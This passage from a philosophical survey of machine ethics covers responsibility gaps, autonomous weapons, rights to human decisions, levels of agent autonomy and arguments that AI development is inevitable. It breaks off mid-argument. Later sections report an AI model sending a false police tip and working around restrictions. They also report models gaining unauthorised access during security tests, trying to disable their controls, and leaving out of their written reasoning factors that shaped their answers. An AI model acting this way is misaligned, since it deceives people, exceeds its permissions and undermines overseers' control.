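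Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, applies a similar idea to war. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even hostile treatment is a relation between persons, and that only facts about the person it targets can justify it. As Madock explains, Sparrow infers that a soldier owes his enemy a minimum of respect, and that shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respect. A robot cannot stand in the relation Nagel describes. Sparrow takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as a sign that people already understand their use as disrespectful.

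One difficulty is that armies already kill people at a distance. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. An artillery crew may never see the people it shells and may know only where they are. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter so much whether a person or a machine does the killing. Their own explanation is that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. But the officer who sends the machine can, as the artillery crew can.

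The word "dignity" is also vague. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) cites a survey that found the justices of the US Supreme Court using it in five different senses, including equality, liberty and the status of an institution. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the word is useful only with a fuller moral theory behind it. He mentions two such theories, one based on what people need to be able to do and be and the other on the rejection of social rank, but finds neither obviously relevant to algorithms. The argument from dignity may still be right, but its supporters have to say what a machine's decision denies people, and one plausible answer is a hearing.

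### A right to a human decision

Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, but nobody discovered this until one conscientious person looked into it. Many people conclude from such cases that everyone should have a right to a human decision. Governments that rule most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right, according to *The right to human decision*.

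Huq argues that a right to a human decision adds something only if it requires a person to use her judgement after the machine has classified someone. People choose the data and design of every such system, so in a loose sense they already take part in all its decisions. Huq examines four possible grounds for the right and concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

- **Accuracy.** People might make fewer mistakes than machines. Huq answers that on tasks both can do, machines often make fewer. American courts do not promise each person a true verdict either, only a procedure that keeps errors to an acceptable level.
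- **The person's part in the decision.** She might value taking part for its own sake, or want to give her reasons. On the first point, Huq observes that most defendants in criminal trials speak through a lawyer, so what the law protects is mainly their freedom to choose who acts for them.
- **The quality of the decision.** The state might owe people a reasoned decision about them as individuals, even if the outcome would be the same.
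- **Effects on society.** Machine decisions might do harm that builds up over time and spreads to people they do not concern directly.

The interest in giving reasons seems the most promising of these. Taylor needed to correct a mistake. Someone else might accept all the facts but ask for an exception because she missed a payment while her son was in hospital. A program that reads only a fixed list of facts cannot consider either request. However, this supports a right to appeal to a person more than a right to have a person make the first decision, and Allen's card company gave him such an appeal by telephone. Hearing the reasons may not even require a person. Huq wrote about the prediction tools of 2020, whereas a language model can read an explanation and change its answer, though one may doubt whether this counts as listening.

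Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people it rates as having a 20 per cent risk of missing a court date do miss it. On practical grounds, he would limit machines to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which good records exist. This includes bail and welfare but excludes many matters that courts now settle by trial. He adds that current tools mostly find correlations and are not well suited to questions about causes or what is right.

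### Hard choices

Some decisions would remain difficult even with more data. Imagine that a law firm and a school each offer a woman a job. The firm pays more, but she cares more about the work at the school. She has learned all she can about both and does not prefer either. This does not have to mean that the offers are equally good. Suppose that the firm adds £500 to the salary. She certainly prefers the new offer to the firm's old one, so if the old offer was exactly as good as the school's, the new one must be better than the school's. But she may well still have no preference between the new offer and the school's. In that case the two original offers were not equal, although neither was better.

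Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and they call two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good. A minority think that one job is better and the woman just doesn't know which. Wang disagrees, citing an example from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable she would be without him, he would still have to decide how much each should count.

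Wang argues that agents built to optimise cannot recognise such choices. Most of these agents combine their objectives into a single score. Suppose an agent rates the firm 8 for pay and 4 for the work, rates the school 4 and 8, and counts both objectives equally, so that each job scores 6. If the rise lifts the firm's pay rating to 8.1, its score becomes 6.05 and the agent picks the firm. Any two scores are either equal or unequal, so a single score cannot represent the woman's state of mind.

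Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on one objective without losing on another. Both jobs would be on this list, but so would options that nobody would find hard to choose between. In Wang's example, the list could include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake does better on taste.

Wang calls this the Identification Problem and thinks it makes agents harder to align with human values. If there is no single correct exchange rate between fairness and efficiency, any precise weights an engineer chooses will misrepresent people's values. Learning the weights from people's behaviour does not help, because a record that someone flew to Lisbon instead of Barcelona does not show whether they preferred Lisbon or just picked one. People may also distrust an adviser who never finds anything hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he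 had decided without effort.

One possible remedy is to give the agent several scoring formulas with slightly different weights. The agent acts if the formulas favour the same option and otherwise treats the choice as hard. For the two jobs, after the rise, a formula that gives pay 60 per cent of the weight favours the firm by 6.46 to 5.6, while one that gives pay 40 per cent favours the school by 6.4 to 5.64. The formulas still disagree, so this agent passes the small-improvement test. Wang has not tested the idea on a real system.

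The agent would then face the Resolution Problem. People can settle a hard choice by thinking about what they want to care about, and Sartre's student would have become a somewhat different person by going to fight. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its objectives this freely, and warns that building such technology might be dangerous, since the agent could come to pursue goals that people do not share. The agent could instead pick at random or ask a person, but a self-driving car has no time to ask, and Wang does not want people to make every hard choice for agents.

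These conclusions apply to fewer machines than the title of Wang's paper suggests. Wang excludes agents built on language models because Wang thinks they predict what a decision-maker would write rather than weigh the options themselves. Mitchell and colleagues had such models in mind when they graded the autonomy of agents, so the argument leaves out many of the systems that people now call agents. The distinction also matters less to customers than to philosophers, because a flight booked by such an agent is booked whether or not the agent weighed the options.

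### How well people decide

Evidence that experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas weakens the case for human judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or statistical table. The mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The two performed about equally in many studies, so the results don't show that experts are useless. But formulas much simpler than today's AI rarely did substantially worse than the experts.

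Later comparisons concern decisions with higher stakes. Huq reports evidence that machine learning makes fewer errors than judges in deciding who should get bail. In a study of people charged with domestic violence, about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released reoffended, and the researchers estimated that a machine could cut this to 10 per cent. Such estimates call for some caution because nobody knows what the people kept in jail would have done if released. Some critics also doubt that anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

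Refusing to use a better machine can do harm. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective tool for predicting which of its water pipes were defective. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Dignity and right reasons seem to have no bearing on that decision. The standard is as clear as in Moor's horse race, because a crew that digs up a pipe can see whether it needs replacing.

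In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that even if people decide badly, it doesn't follow that machines should decide instead, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their argument is strongest for decisions that require more than a prediction. A tool may correctly estimate that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of committing another crime, but whether that is enough to jail him depends on how many harmless people it is acceptable to lock up to prevent one crime.

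Accuracy doesn't settle what is fair, either. A court might want the same share of harmless defendants to be jailed in every racial group, and also the same share of jailed defendants to be harmless. Huq notes that equalising one such measure inevitably makes another unequal, and that returning to human judges would not solve the problem, since they can distribute their errors just as unequally and make more of them.

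One study of rules for sharing livers divided the work in a way that Moor might have approved of. It used a computer to simulate hundreds of policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to the people who make transplant policy. The hospital could do the same with operations. A machine may be better than any doctor at using the hospital's records to work out which patients are likely to survive, but the records don't contain the right answer to whether a young patient with a poor chance should go ahead of an old one with a good chance.

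## Arguments that no one would answer for what machines do

Suppose a hospital lets a machine decide who gets an operation, and it refuses a patient who should have had one. Her family will want to know whom to blame. The surgeons did not make the decision, and the engineers who built the machine knew nothing about her case. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for blame. Some philosophers think the prospect of such gaps is a reason not to let machines make certain decisions, even if the machines would usually decide well.

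### Control and foresight

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing (Blog of the APA, 2023). *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) shows how these two conditions settle who is to blame for ordinary machines. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody is to blame when a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so society bears the loss.

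Matthias argued that machines that learn upset this arrangement. Suppose the rover photographs the ground, records which kinds were hard to cross, and steers itself. If it then drives into a hole, the technician can't be blamed for steering it there. The programmer can say that the program worked properly but acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias gave similar examples on Earth. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a child.

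Machines that learn by trial and error will make some errors even if they are well built. Their faults are also harder to find in advance. An engineer can read the rules in a symbolic program and correct a bad one, but a neural network has no written rules to check. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society could either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

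His examples don't quite support this. The makers of the robot dog could not have predicted that it would hit this particular child, but they could have foreseen that a dog that alters its own gait might run into somebody, and they could have limited its speed. The law usually requires no more foresight than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a person is typically liable if she caused the harm, she was at fault because her act made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort that her act made likely. A driver who reads her messages at the wheel can therefore be liable without knowing whom she will hit. Matthias allowed that the lift's maker might be to blame for selling it without a proper warning, but he treated this as a separate point.

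A gap in responsibility is more plausible if everyone took reasonable care. Matthias described a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, and it is hard to say that the designers wronged her. But somebody decided that a clinic was better with this program than without it, and that person can be asked to defend the decision.

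### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He considers an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. The bombing would normally count as a war crime, and a court would try a human pilot for it, so Sparrow asks who could be held responsible when there is no pilot.

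He first ruled out holding the programmers responsible. If they had warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. They also built it to make choices they could not predict, and he thought blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander ordered the mission but not the massacre. Armies hold officers responsible for stray shells, but a shell does not select its target. Sparrow grants that we could insist on blaming officers, but says we would then sometimes hold them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) calls this passage the classic statement of the argument.

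Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If no person can justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, that leaves only the machine, which nobody can punish. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes Sparrow's claim about the commander. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that people can be responsible for what happens under their command. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks surrendering soldiers, and sends it anyway, has exposed them to that danger. This seems right, but it does not cover an officer who had every reason to think the weapon was safe.

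For that officer, the outcome depends on Sparrow's premise about just wars. Rifles and bombs sometimes kill the wrong people because of defects nobody could have found, and few people conclude that armies should be forbidden to use them. Sparrow could answer that a defect is an accident, whereas the aircraft chose to bomb the prisoners. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to credit a weapon with genuine decisions but not with responsibility for them. That view isn't obviously incoherent, since small children decide things without being fully to blame for them. But anyone who agrees with Searle that machines have no beliefs or desires will find it hard to say the aircraft chose anything, so the bombing will look much more like an accident.

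### Ways to close the gap

Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people were involved. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, a hospital buys it, and a manager picks the settings. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible when it fails. But people may still be to blame even when it is hard to trace who they are. If four people were each careless, each deserves some of the blame, and investigators could work out how much from good records. Dividing the blame does not solve the problem if all four were careful and only the combination of their work was dangerous.

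Another remedy is strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault. In English law, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to compensate anyone it injures, however well they built the cage. A similar rule for the hospital's machine would compensate the patient's family and give the hospital a reason to buy a safer machine and keep checking it. Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can provide compensation and encourage caution without finding anyone to blame, though it would not give the family someone who did wrong and ought to be sorry.

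Some philosophers propose that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, and that the weapon be forbidden if nobody is willing. One objection is that volunteering for blame does not make a person blameworthy, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence for burglary is not guilty of the burglary. However, a general who accepted responsibility in this way would take on a duty to test the weapon and monitor it, and she would deserve blame if she failed to do so. The proposal works best as a way to create new obligations before anything goes wrong.

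Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denying that technology creates a gap at all. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. After something bad happens, people look for a culprit, but they also demand explanations and changes, and they can still demand both when a machine was involved. Tigard's view fits most everyday failures, but it offers less to someone who thinks a massacre calls for punishment.

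### Blaming and punishing machines

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's difficulty the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. One reply is that courts already punish companies, which have no feelings. But a fine takes money from shareholders, and managers may lose their jobs, and these people do have feelings. An AI system owns nothing that a court could take. Its engineers could switch it off or retrain it, which might stop it from doing the same thing again, but this is more like repairing a lift than punishing a criminal. It is also unclear which system to punish, because thousands of copies of one model may be running at once. Retraining would change the successors of all of them because of what one copy did.

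John Danaher also warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who have been badly harmed want to see somebody punished, and that if no one deserves punishment, they may target an innocent person.

Blame can be appropriate without punishment, as it is between friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a responsible agent must be able to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control her conduct accordingly. A large language model can explain why it is wrong to lie to the police and will often refuse to help somebody do it. Judged only by its performance, it has each of these capacities to some degree, though its control is unreliable. Searle would reply that it doesn't understand any norms.

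Matthias also draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, for whom being responsible means being a proper target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. We resent a colleague who reads our private letters because she ought to have cared about our feelings and did not. If a machine cannot care about anyone, resenting it for not caring makes little sense. Someone who came to believe that a machine was conscious might disagree. Until then, blaming machines risks giving the companies that build them an excuse.

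### A false tip to the police

A minor incident from 2026 shows how these views apply to a real agent. In July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form on the page to say it might have information about the case, although it had none. The message went to spam, and investigators never received it.

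According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other unintended actions, and calls their real-world impact "minimal".

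Matthias could point out that nobody at Anthropic chose to send the tip or could have predicted it, since the pages were random and the model made up its own tasks. But somebody decided to let a model act on other people's live websites. According to ABC News, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. People who write such a list have already thought about what might go wrong, and they could reasonably have included making a false statement on a stranger's form. Anthropic therefore seems open to the criticism that it was careless, though the list also shows that it took some care.

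The delay is easier to judge. The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. People can check what a learning machine has done even if they could not predict it. If one named manager had accepted responsibility for the exercise in advance, she would have had a good reason to check in July.

Anthropic had built the model and was running it, so it could not pass the blame to a customer. Many people inside the company may have contributed to what happened, but the police did not have to work out who. They complained to Anthropic, which explained what had happened and said it was changing its training. Tigard could cite this as responsibility working much as it always has. If detectives had spent weeks on the tip, strict liability could have made Anthropic pay for their time, though it would have done little for a grieving family given false hope.

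The case would be harder if a small firm had built an agent on Anthropic's model and sold it to a customer, who then gave it a vague instruction. Anthropic, the firm and the customer could each plausibly blame the other two.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That description does not fit the tip very well, because nothing in the instructions ruled out forms. A person with the same instructions would have seen that they were meant to avoid bothering or harming anyone, and would have left the form alone. Dreyfus had long argued that no list of rules can replace this kind of sense. If asked, Claude may well have been able to say that false tips are wrong, but it did not apply this in this case.

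### Keeping people in control

One could refuse to give up so much control in the first place, rather than ask afterwards whom to blame. Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by collecting statements about AI agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified fourteen recurring values in these statements and considered what happens to each as a system moves up their five levels of autonomy.

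They found that risk grows with autonomy for nine of the values: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For example, an agent connected to a bank account can make purchases for its owner, but it can also empty the account. Security worsens sharply at the top level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and may open holes that its developers never thought of. At lower levels, developers decide what code an agent can run and can block it from contacting outsiders. For the other five values (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they found that autonomy could bring both benefits and risks.

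Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. They recommend partly autonomous agents that people can reliably override.

Their method shows whether risks and benefits rise or fall as autonomy increases, but not by how much. A risk might double from one level to the next or rise by a hundredth, and the benefits might rise faster. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet also say that each higher level offers more assistance because the agent needs less guidance. They mention the view that fully autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and answer that people should keep some control even over human-level AI.

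A stronger objection is that a system low on their scale can still have power over people, as the card company's computer did. The Philadelphia tip required no new code either. The model only had to complete a form, which an agent below the top level can do, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would not have prevented it. An agent that writes and runs its own programs on a sealed computer, however, can do very little harm. An agent's access and whether people can undo its actions seem to matter more than whether a person or the agent writes the steps.

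Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the sealed computer is a predefined constraint, so the agent inside it is not fully autonomous in their sense, and that such constraints fail. ABC News reports that Anthropic had earlier found three incidents in which its models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These incidents are good evidence for stronger barriers and closer monitoring. They support a ban only if the barriers can't be made reliable enough, and how reliable is enough may depend on what an agent could reach if they failed.

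Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. On their three-level scale, a first-level system achieves objectives that people set, a second-level system adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it reaches the third level without responsible human oversight. By this standard, an agent that writes all its own code to book the flight its owner asked for is not fully autonomous.

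The paper gives twelve arguments, ranging from human extinction to job losses. Several concern systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended. In one experiment it cites, leading models tried to disable the controls on them when researchers strongly urged them to pursue a goal. This is directly relevant to autonomy, since oversight is of little use if a system can switch it off. Other arguments are less specific to autonomy. For example, bias in training data also affects a program that only advises, and a human supervisor may share the bias. The paper also cites a rise in reported AI incidents, from under 100 to more than 600, which began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. More people were also using AI and more journalists were writing about it, so the figures don't show that autonomy was the cause.

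Adewumi and colleagues discuss an objection based on Immanuel Kant's idea that to be autonomous is to act on universal moral principles and not merely on desires. If so, a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, and nobody would need to fear it. They answer that people are autonomous and still start wars. A follower of Kant would say that people who start unjust wars are not acting autonomously. But this reply doesn't address their concern, which is about machines that choose their own goals, whether or not those machines are autonomous in Kant's sense.

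Another objection is that human supervisors slow everything down. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them feeling useless and take away their autonomy. They leave it to the developers in each field to decide how supervision should work. That is a serious omission, because a supervisor who approves hundreds of actions an hour may stop reading them and would then take the blame for decisions she had not really made.

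### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher's worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. He argued as follows:

1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Relying on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

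A city council might use a program to decide which families get a council flat. Danaher distinguished the worry that such a program might use data collected in secret from the worry that nobody can follow how it reaches its decisions. The council could deal with the first by publishing all its data, but the second would remain if the program were too complicated for anyone to understand. A family that was refused a flat could vote against the councillors at the next election, but neither the councillors nor the opposition could tell the family why it had been refused.

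Some people think good results are enough to make a government legitimate. Danaher compared algocracy, or rule by algorithm, with rule by experts, which can also be defended on the grounds that the rulers know better. Most democrats reject that defense, partly because the people who lose out could reasonably refuse to accept the experts' authority. A more practical objection to requiring that people understand decisions is that most citizens accept that a central bank may set interest rates, though few understand how it does so. But the bankers understand it to some extent and a parliament can question them, whereas there is nobody to question about a decision that no one understands.

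A language model could give every family a clear explanation, but that explanation might not be the real one. Adewumi and colleagues cite research which found that models sometimes omit from their written reasoning things that affected their answers. Danaher considered both resisting algocracy and accommodating it, such as by improving people's ability to understand the systems, and doubted that either would fully succeed.

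His first premise is too strong for decisions whose results anyone can check, such as where to dig for Flint's defective pipes. Nobody can check in this way whether a flat went to the family that most deserved it, so a family turned down needs reasons it can dispute.

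## The argument that objections will not stop development

A council might accept every step of Danaher's argument and still buy the program, because it would save staff time, a nearby council might already have one, and few voters might ask how it worked. Several founders of machine ethics treated the arrival of autonomous machines as certain, and gave that as a reason to start making them behave well.

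### From Kant and Bentham to driverless trains

Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had also studied AI, told the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) in an interview that he was not an ethicist. He took his ideas for an article about morality in machines to an ethicist, Gary Varner. Allen began by asking whether a computer could calculate what the theories of Immanuel Kant or Jeremy Bentham require people to do. Allen and Varner wrote the article, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), with Jason Zinser. An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do.

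Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a moral version of Turing's game. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of something a person did and one of something a machine did, without being told which is which. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance. This tests conduct instead of conversation and does not require settling whether the machine has a mind. They recognized that the standard might be too low, since people often behave badly.

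In 2006 Allen and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems were coming whether people liked it or not, on the modest evidence of driverless trains at airports, robot couriers in hospitals and robot vacuum cleaners. They also made a separate forecast, that designing artificial moral agents was "necessary and inevitable", because autonomous systems were growing more complex. Hundreds of engineers at different companies may contribute to one machine, so perhaps nobody fully understands how it will respond to something new. If its makers cannot foresee every situation, the machine must be able to judge which of its options are acceptable.

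Wendell Wallach wrote in 2008 that people would gradually come to rely on decision-making machines. A program that only advises doctors may end up making the decisions in practice, because a doctor who overrules it may later have its advice used against them in a lawsuit. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach wrote that either engineers must build moral decision-making into autonomous robots, or people must stop such robots from spreading to ever more activities.

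Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* also appeared in 2009. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it covers whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers to make moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should proceed, but most of the book is about the last question. To illustrate the need, Wallach and Allen cite the American blackout of 2003, when software began shutting down power plants and left people almost no time to step in.

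In the National Humanities Center's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen observed that machines increasingly worked in the same spaces as people with little human oversight, but he thought machines that could follow moral principles were still a remote prospect.

### Functional morality and Moor's four levels

Wallach and Allen proposed a lower standard that engineers could try to meet, which they call functional morality. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to moral considerations, whether or not it is conscious or can be blamed. They contrast this with operational morality, which a machine has when its designers foresee the situations it will meet and build in the right responses. A drug pump that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum has operational morality. It would need functional morality to respond sensibly to a patient who refuses a drug she needs.

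James Moor, who had argued with Weizenbaum thirty years earlier, drew similar lines. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished the following kinds of agent. (The drug pump is an added illustration.)

| Kind of agent | What it does | Moor's example | A hospital drug pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Any pump, since it can help or harm a patient |
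| Implicit ethical agent | Follows safeguards that its designers built in | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Refuses doses above a maximum |
| Explicit ethical agent | Applies general moral principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | A robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane | Weighs a patient's refusal against the harm of missing a dose |
| Full ethical agent | Does the same, and has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about something | A normal adult | A pump with a mind of its own, if there could be one |

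Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, which would be sophisticated enough to matter without being so advanced that they might never exist. He saw no need to settle whether a robot could be conscious, because a chess program plays well without consciousness. He concluded that as robots became more autonomous, people would have to give them more ethical capabilities, "like it or not".

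Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, draw on Aristotle's account of voluntary action to object that Moor's levels stretch the word "ethical". In their view a cash machine is merely reliable, and calling it honest is like a child calling a doll good. They say that even an explicit ethical agent only follows its algorithm. It can choose the means to a goal but never the goal, and a moral agent must be able to choose both. Their complaint about the word is fair, but it makes less difference to the patient, who is better off with a pump that handles her refusal properly, whether or not the pump counts as ethical.

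### The argument in steps

None of the founders set out the whole argument for thinking that objections will make no difference. They stated parts of it, and a reader has to supply the rest:

1. Most possibility objections deny that machines think or understand, not that they can do useful work. (Partly stated.)
2. Buyers pay for useful work. (Supplied.)
3. People hand decisions to machines in small steps. (Stated.)
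4. Many developers compete, so if one stops, others carry on. (Supplied.)
5. Desirability objections can affect development only through law, social norms and demand. (Supplied.)
6. Law, norms and demand will not turn against autonomous agents strongly enough to stop them. (Supplied.)
7. So philosophical objections will not stop the development of autonomous agents.

Allen and colleagues came close to stating the point about possibility objections when they set aside the dispute over strong AI. Wallach added that even if robots can never be true moral decision-makers, because they lack consciousness or free will, people still need to keep them from doing harm. This reasoning fits Searle's objection well, since he granted that a machine might behave exactly like someone who understands, but it doesn't fit the objections of Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith, or Bender and Koller, who all predicted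 that machines would fail at things buyers care about. If they had been right, customers would have noticed the failures themselves.

The small steps matter because they leave an objector with nothing obvious to object to. A card company might first have its computer flag odd purchases for a clerk. Later the computer blocks the card and the clerk can undo the block, and later still the company stops employing clerks at night. No one ever meets to decide whether machines should make complex decisions. However, people can also take small steps back, as the city of Flint did when it gave people back the choice of where to dig.

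Competition is a strong reason to doubt that companies will hold back voluntarily. If a company gives up a profitable product because Weizenbaum persuaded its founders, a rival will probably sell something similar. Competition is a much weaker reason to doubt that a law would work, because a law binds every company in the country at once. A government might still hesitate for fear of falling behind other countries, but then the argument depends on competition between governments rather than between companies.

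The claim that desirability objections work only through law, norms and demand is nearly trivial, since there is hardly any other way for an argument to affect what people build. Societies use these forces to stop most of the things they do stop, so the conclusion depends heavily on the sixth premise, that these forces will not be strong enough in this case. That premise is a prediction about politics and markets, and being right about minds or morality would not give anyone special insight into it.

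Turing's brief dismissal of the "heads in the sand" objection can seem to support this argument. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps sought in the transmigration of souls. He suspected that it appealed especially to intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are inclined to base human superiority on it. His joke is fair because dread is no evidence that thinking machines are impossible. But it does not answer someone who believes they are possible and wants to ban them for that reason, since dread, if well founded, is a good reason not to build them.

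### Four conclusions that people run together

The claim that objections will not *halt* development is the easiest to defend. It is true if even one determined company or government continues development, so it needs only a weak version of the sixth premise.

The founders believed that objections could slow development. Wallach accepted that policy restrictions would slow research. Allen and colleagues give the example of the London Underground, which first tested driverless trains in April 1964. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted that the trains were safe, so drivers kept responsibility for taking them through stations. By 2006 computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, but a human driver was still in the cab. This had more to do with jobs and safety than with philosophy, though Allen and colleagues felt sure that most passengers would still want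 human judgement in some crises. Resistance did not stop automation, but it helped to delay it for about forty years.

If development is inevitable, neither philosophical objections nor practical obstacles will prevent it. But even if objections have no effect, the machines might never arrive because they cost too much or don't work. Allen and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether the apparent technological barriers to AI were real. They said they were not futurists and were interested only in incremental steps from existing technology. They could reasonably be confident that trains and hospital couriers would become more autonomous, but their evidence did not show that human-level AI was inevitable.

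The conclusion that development *ought* to continue needs a premise about value, for example that the machines will do more good than harm. Allen and colleagues assert that the benefits will most likely outweigh the harms, but this claim is separate from their forecast and needs its own evidence. Sison and Redín point out that nobody is obliged to use landmines and nuclear arsenals, or to invent better ones, just because they exist.

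Formosa and Ryan favour building some artificial moral agents, but in *Making Moral Machines* they agree that inevitability is not a reason in favour of anything. They suggest that the argument is better put as advice not to oppose what is bound to happen. Effort spent on a hopeless campaign could go into making the machines safer, but people often have good reason to delay or limit what they cannot prevent, as doctors do when they treat patients who will all die eventually.

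The founders' other remarks suggest that they meant something milder than inevitability. Allen and colleagues wrote that if there are clear limits to how well people can develop or manage artificial moral agents, people should turn from "a false reliance on autonomous systems" to more human intervention. They also asked whether the project should wait until someone had settled who would be responsible for the machines' actions. Wallach posed a choice between building in morality and stopping the spread of autonomous robots, which makes sense only if stopping is possible. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the phrase "whether we like it or not", but they fit a forecast that autonomous machines will spread unless they turn out to behave intolerably.

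### The emergency call

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, then both at Delft University of Technology, accept that autonomous machines are spreading. They cite industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose by 25 per cent in 2015, to 41,060. But they deny that these machines must therefore be able to reason about morality.

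They first reply to the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who argued that almost any everyday situation can become a moral dilemma for a robot, because whatever it does or fails to do might hurt somebody. They answer that if every machine in such a situation needed moral reasoning, industrial robots would need it too. If harm includes the theft of personal data, so would any television, fridge or kettle with an internet connection. They think what matters is whether people have given the machine a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly works among morally serious matters, and its trainers make sure that it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

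This leads to a dilemma for anyone who calls artificial moral agents inevitable:
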